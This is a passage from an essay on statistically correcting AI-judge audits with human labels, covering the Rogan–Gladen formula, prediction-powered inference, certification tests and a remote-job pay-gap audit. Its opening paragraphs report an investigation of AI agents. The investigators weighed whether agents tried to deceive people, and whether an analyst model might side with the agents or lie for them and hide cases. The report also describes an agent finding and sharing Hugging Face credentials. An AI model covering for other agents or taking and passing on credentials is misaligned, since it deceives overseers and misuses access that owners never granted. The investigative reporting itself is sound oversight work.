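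The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the most vulnerable. Quotations can't show that something was rare, so the finding depends on the sweeps having caught most cases. An analyst that sided with the agents, or lied for them, would hide the cases that could disprove it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their scans could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

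They still have reasons to trust their main conclusions. Their data were nearly complete by the third visit, and they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, which let them follow a project from one agent to the next. They read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves. Their finding about deception also matched the impressions of OpenAI's researchers, whose separate, unfinished monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far.

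A label can be wrong even when the data is complete, and OpenAI's monitoring may have missed the same things. The traced messages are stronger evidence because they connect what one agent wrote with what another then did. OpenAI's report gives the same outline of events, though it drew partly on the outside investigation. The two accounts differ in some details. For July 10, OpenAI describes an agent finding and sharing 14 Hugging Face credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.

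The investigators are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand. They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but people could not have done a similar investigation in the six days available.

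## Correcting an audit with human labels

Wijk and colleagues had no human-labeled sample for measuring how often their analysts were wrong. An audit team that has such a sample can estimate the auditor's errors and remove their average effect from the count, even if it doesn't know which verdicts outside the sample are wrong.

In the running example, the classifier raised 1,890 flags, of which 900 (47.6%) were correct. The auditor confirmed 95% of the correct flags and rejected 70% of the incorrect ones. It confirmed 1,152 flags in total, so precision appeared to be 61.0%.

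### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It starts from the relation given earlier:

observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

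For the running example, this is (0.6095 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.3095 / 0.65, or 47.6%.

The division also magnifies any error in the inputs. With a divisor of 0.65, a one-point error in the observed share becomes a 1.5-point error in the answer. For Claude Opus 4 with a basic prompt on the Tencent alarms, the divisor would be 0.09, and the same error would become 11 points. If an auditor does no better than chance, the divisor is zero and the formula is undefined.

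### Uncertainty in the auditor's error rates

The calculation above used the auditor's exact error rates, but a real team has to estimate them. Suppose people label a random 200 of the 1,890 flags. They will find about 105 wrong flags, and the team can measure specificity only on those. A measured specificity of 70% would have a Wilson interval of 61% to 78%. Putting those two endpoints into the formula gives precisions of 39% and 53%, respectively.

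A confidence interval that ignores this is far too narrow. Lee and colleagues therefore combine three sources of uncertainty. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, their squared standard error is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × C(1 − C)/m₀ + θ² × S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S + C − 1)².

In this formula, p is the share of n flags that the auditor confirmed, θ is the corrected share, and S and C are the auditor's sensitivity and specificity. The human-labeled sample contains m₁ correct flags and m₀ incorrect ones. In the example, the auditor read every flag, so the first term drops out if the team only wants the precision of this list. The other two terms give a 95% margin of ±7.8 points. An ordinary interval around the auditor's raw share would be narrower, at 61.0% ± 2.2 points, but it would be wrong because it doesn't account for the auditor's errors.

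Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that graded 1,000 items, with 200 human labels. Intervals around the raw count almost never contained the true value, except at the few values where the judge's false positives and false negatives balanced. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

Dividing the human labels well between right and wrong flags makes the interval somewhat narrower. If the auditor makes few errors of either kind, the best ratio of wrong flags to right ones is roughly

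((1 − p) / p) × √((1 − C) / (1 − S)).

The rule assigns more labels to the kind of flag that the auditor misjudges more often and to the kind that seems more common. In the example, the ratio is 0.64 × √6, or about 1.6, so people should label 122 wrong flags and 78 right ones. That gives a margin of 7.4 points, while an equal split would give 7.9.

The rule is hard to apply to new flags because nobody knows which ones are wrong before reading them. Using the auditor's verdicts to choose which flags to read would distort the measured error rates. For example, if people read only flags that the auditor had rejected, its sensitivity would appear to be zero. The rule is more useful when a team can draw on a collection that people have already labeled.

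### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the auditor's sensitivity or specificity. Count each verdict of "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0, for people and auditor alike. Over any list of flags,

average human label = average auditor label + average of (human label − auditor label).

The team knows the first average on the right exactly because the auditor has labeled the whole list. It estimates the second from a random sample that people have also labeled. The difference is 0 for a flag on which people and the auditor agree, +1 for a right flag that the auditor rejected and −1 for a wrong flag that it confirmed. A random sample of 200 flags from the running example would include about 5 with a difference of +1 and 31 with a difference of −1. Over many samples the difference averages −13.33 points, so the corrected estimate averages 60.95 −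 13.33 = 47.62%.

The team could also ignore the auditor and report the share of the 200 flags that people found right. But human labels vary between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.50, while most of the differences are 0 and their standard deviation is 0.40. The margin is therefore 5.6 points with the auditor's help and 6.9 without it. People would have to label 306 flags to reach 5.6 points alone, so the auditor is worth about 106 human labels. (These margins ignore a small reduction for having sampled a tenth of a finite list.)

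A tuned version, PPI++, gives the auditor's labels less weight when they are less informative. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.68. The table compares the methods on the same example.

| Method, with 200 human labels | 95% margin | Human labels needed for the same margin without the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.8 points | 159 |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points | 200 |
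| Prediction-powered inference | 5.6 points | 306 |
| Tuned version | 5.2 points | 359 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than discarding the auditor's verdicts. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does better. For example, if half the items are truly positive and the auditor's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%.

Untuned prediction-powered inference can also make an estimate less precise. On the Tencent alarms, Claude Opus 4 with the basic prompt disagreed with the human labels so often that adding its verdicts would have widened the margin of error by about a third. Tuned prediction-powered inference would have given those verdicts a weight of about 0.09, nearly ignoring them.

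### Which correction to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the three corrections in the table generally rank in that order, though where human labels alone rank among them depends on the judge. When people label a random sample of the items and the judge is imperfect but better than chance, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. With the best weight, the tuned version has the smallest variance any standard method can achieve.

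In their simulations, the tuned version typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the untuned one. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge and a random tenth of the votes as the human sample. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version, 35 to 44 with the untuned one and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

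The paper doesn't compare these results with results from human votes alone. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, so a tenth is 41 to 49. By a rough calculation, that many votes alone would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide. Both judges predicted the votes poorly, and using them apparently didn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works if the human labels come from a different collection with a different share of positives, provided that the auditor's error rates are the same in both. Suppose the 200 labels came from last month's flags, 80% of which were right. The auditor would have confirmed 82% of those, so the average difference would be only −2 points. Prediction-powered inference would correct this month's 61.0% to 59.0%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 47.6%. But I see no reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen when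 the labels come from a fresh random sample of the flags under audit.

With very few human labels, it can help to limit the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the failure rate and judge error rates that together best fit the human and judge labels, while keeping each error rate within a range calculated from the human sample. This adds some bias if the true error rate lies outside the range, but it reduces random variation. Mean squared error, which reflects both, was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when items were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

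### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a failure rate is below an acceptable limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this. The test assumes that the rate is at or above the limit, and passes the system only if the judge's results would be unlikely under that assumption. The team chooses the acceptable risk of passing a system that should fail, usually 5%.

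Suppose that at most 25% of a classifier's flags may be wrong, and that the auditor from the running example rejects 70% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones. If exactly 25% of the flags were wrong, the auditor would reject 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 5%, or 21.25%, of all flags. A team that compared the auditor's rejection rate directly with the 25% limit could pass a classifier with a rejection rate of 24%, even though about 29% of its flags were wrong.

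The test therefore starts from a threshold of 21.25% and lowers it to allow for chance, including uncertainty about the auditor's error rates. With 10,000 audited flags and 200 human labels, the classifier passes if the auditor rejects less than about 17.7% of the flags. The table shows how good a classifier must be to have an even chance of passing.

| Test | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|
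| 200 human labels alone | 20.0% |
| This auditor, with error rates estimated from 200 human labels | 19.6% |
| A better auditor that rejects 90% of wrong flags, with estimated error rates | 21.6% |
| This auditor, with error rates known exactly | 24.0% |

A higher figure is better because the test then fails fewer classifiers that meet the limit. Using this auditor is slightly worse than using none, and almost all of the shortfall comes from estimating its error rates. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating these rates the "oracle gap", and found a significant gap in their own comparisons. Their test also passed fewer acceptable systems than versions based on prediction-powered inference. They accept this because explicit error rates help a team choose a judge and decide how many labels to collect.

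### How many human labels an auditor can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. A judge that is no more accurate than the model will misgrade at least 100 of the answers. The most useful judge of this kind would reject all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. The 800 answers it accepted would all be right, but so would half of the 200 it rejected. This judge would save about 44% of the human labels. The saving approaches 50% as the model's errors become rarer, but never exceeds it.

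This is discouraging for anyone who wants to evaluate the newest models with older ones. The limit need not apply when a strong model audits a weak classifier. The auditor in the running example judges 82% of the flags correctly, while only 48% of the classifier's flags are right. Even so, with the tuned method it saves only 44% of the human labels (200 instead of 359). An auditor that recognized 90% of both right and wrong flags would save about 64%. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than their theoretical limit.

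### Choosing which items people label

All of these corrections depend on a human-labeled sample that represents the items under audit. Errors that the auditor shares with the classifier can make a sample of ordinary items badly misleading. Suppose people measure the auditor's specificity on ordinary items and get 70%, but it recognizes only 40% of the wrong flags. It will confirm 76.7% of all the flags, and the Rogan–Gladen formula will "correct" this to

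(0.7667 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 71.8%.

The true figure is still 47.6%, which the formula gives (0.1667 / 0.35) when it uses the correct specificity of 40%. Labeling more ordinary items would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

Having people label a random sample of the flags keeps shared errors from biasing the result, because people then see the auditor's errors as often as they occur among flags. With prediction-powered inference, the average difference would be −29 points and the estimate would be 47.6%. But the auditor would contribute almost nothing, since the margin with 200 labels would be 7.0 points, slightly worse than with human labels alone.

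A sample chosen to train a classifier may not be suitable for correcting an audit. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a search for notices of investigation in about 2.8 million pages of California police records. Because such notices are rare, the project favored pages with telltale words and limited the number from each county, which is a sensible way to collect training examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers on 91.5% of about 460 of these pages, but it called borderline pages notices more often than they did. Its error rate could be quite different on the whole collection, which has a different mix of easy and borderline pages. The reviewers also saw another model's label and reason before they decided, which may have influenced them.

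*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) sends people the comparisons its system is least certain about. This can be efficient for fixing individual verdicts, but an unweighted average over the hardest cases would overstate the auditor's error rate. As with the retested chlamydia patients, a team that samples some items more heavily than others has to weight the results accordingly.

Uneven sampling can improve the estimate if it is done properly. In the running example, 74% of the flags the auditor confirmed are right, compared with 6% of those it rejected. Because the rejected flags are nearly all wrong, labeling each one adds less information. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, assigns labels in proportion to a group's size multiplied by how much its members vary. Here it would assign 148 of the 200 labels to confirmed flags and 52 to rejected ones. Weighting the two results by group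 size would then give a margin of error of 5.0 points, the smallest of any method considered here.

### When people disagree about the labels

The corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If labelers accept every correct flag but also 15% of the incorrect ones, the corrected precision will settle at about 55.5% instead of the true 47.6%, no matter how many flags they read.

Some disagreements are about definitions rather than facts. Farahat, who audited labels of remote jobs on LinkedIn, had a person and a language model judge each posting under a written protocol. They initially agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings. Most disputes were about what counts as remote, such as whether to include a job with some days at home or a field job with no office. Farahat settled these disputes with a single written rule instead of case by case.

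Many postings didn't specify where the work took place. Farahat marked these as undetermined and calculated the results twice, once using the employer's own remote-work field and once counting them as not remote. The estimated pay gap hardly changed. Auditors could do the same with flags that people can't decide about. If there are 10 of these among 200 flags, the precision is 5 points higher when all 10 are counted as right than when all 10 are counted as wrong. Readers should see this range alongside the sampling margin.

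Seeing the outcome can influence human labels too. When Farahat's human reader could see salaries, the relationship between pay and the reader's remote labels was about three times as steep as when salaries were hidden. The comparison used only 200 postings, so Farahat treats it as suggestive. The language model showed no such effect.

### Remote jobs in San Diego

*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a few human labels can change a result. The study examined whether remote jobs pay more, using a classifier's labels to decide which jobs were remote. It shows that treating such labels as ordinary data can produce a confidence interval of about the right width around the wrong value.

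According to Farahat, the researchers drew 1,000 job postings at random and read the 26 that the classifier had flagged as remote. Nine of the 26 were not remote, so 35% of the flags were wrong (Wilson interval 19% to 54%), even though the classifier's false-positive rate was only about 0.9%.

Wrong flags like these make the pay gap look smaller because they put non-remote jobs in the remote group. If a third of that group is not remote and earns ordinary pay, the estimated gap shrinks by about a third. The researchers' correction raised the estimated gap by 62% on a logarithmic scale.

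Nobody read the other 974 postings, so the check could not show how many remote jobs the classifier had missed. Christensen and colleagues later assumed that misses were as common as wrong flags, then tried assuming they were twice as common. That may be reasonable for a classifier trained on similar postings, but someone would have to read the unflagged postings to confirm it.

### Missed remote jobs on LinkedIn

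In Farahat's LinkedIn data, the assumption would have been badly wrong. Measured against the employer's field, the language model wrongly flagged about 300 postings and missed 2,637 (see table). The misses made the estimated pay gap too small.

| Labels used | Pay gap between remote and other jobs |
|---|---|
| Employer's field | 16.2% |
| Language model | 9.0% |
| Language model, wrong flags removed | 8.0% |
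| Language model, misses removed | 16.5% |
| Language model, same number of misses but chosen at random | 13.7% |

The last row shows that about two-thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. The missed jobs tended to be better paid, so missing them lowered the average pay of the jobs labeled remote and raised the average pay of the comparison group.

A correction based only on error rates can't fix this, because those rates contain no information about pay. Farahat instead used prediction-powered inference, comparing the human and model labels posting by posting and linking each difference to that job's salary.

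### A stratified audit

Farahat based this correction on a stratified audit, which divides the collection into groups and samples from each one. A simple random sample of 250 postings would have included only about 18 remote jobs that the model had missed, too few for a good correction.

Farahat first sorted the postings into ten groups by how likely the model was to flag a job of that type, given its industry, experience level and working arrangement. He then split each group into flagged and unflagged postings. After a first round of reading, he used Neyman's rule to assign more labels to the subgroups where errors would affect the pay gap most. Where the first round found no errors in n random postings, the plan used an error rate of 3/n, because the true rate could still be about that high.

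This mattered most for 28,500 unflagged postings with no words suggesting remote work. None of the 336 that Farahat's readers checked was remote, so probably fewer than about 0.9% of the group were. Before the second round, the upper limit was 3.3%, or as many as 940 remote jobs.

The readers saw neither the model's label nor the salary, and had to quote the words they based each decision on. To hide the salaries, Farahat at first removed every sentence that mentioned pay, but in 6% to 12% of postings this also removed the statement that the job was remote. Farahat solved this by masking only the amounts.

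After 650 postings, the corrected pay gap was about 15%, close to the 16.2% from the employer's field. The correction had used that field only for postings that didn't mention where the work took place, if at all. But the 95% interval ran from about 8% to 21%, so the audit alone could not rule out the original 9%. The reference labels also depended partly on a language model. A person checked a random 38 of the postings that this model had called on-site or uninformative and overturned none of the decisions that mattered, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 8%.

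Farahat also simulated audits of different sizes, treating the employer's field as the truth. To estimate the pay gap for remote jobs with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, an audit would need 2,100 to 3,000 postings. Farahat improved the labels by also counting a job as remote if its location was simply "United States", which raised the share of remote jobs caught from 45% to 72%. With these labels, about 1,500 postings would be enough. The required audit size doesn't depend on how many postings the model labels. When Farahat used the original labels and sampled groups roughly in proportion to their size, the corrected estimate was no more precise than one based on the audited postings alone.
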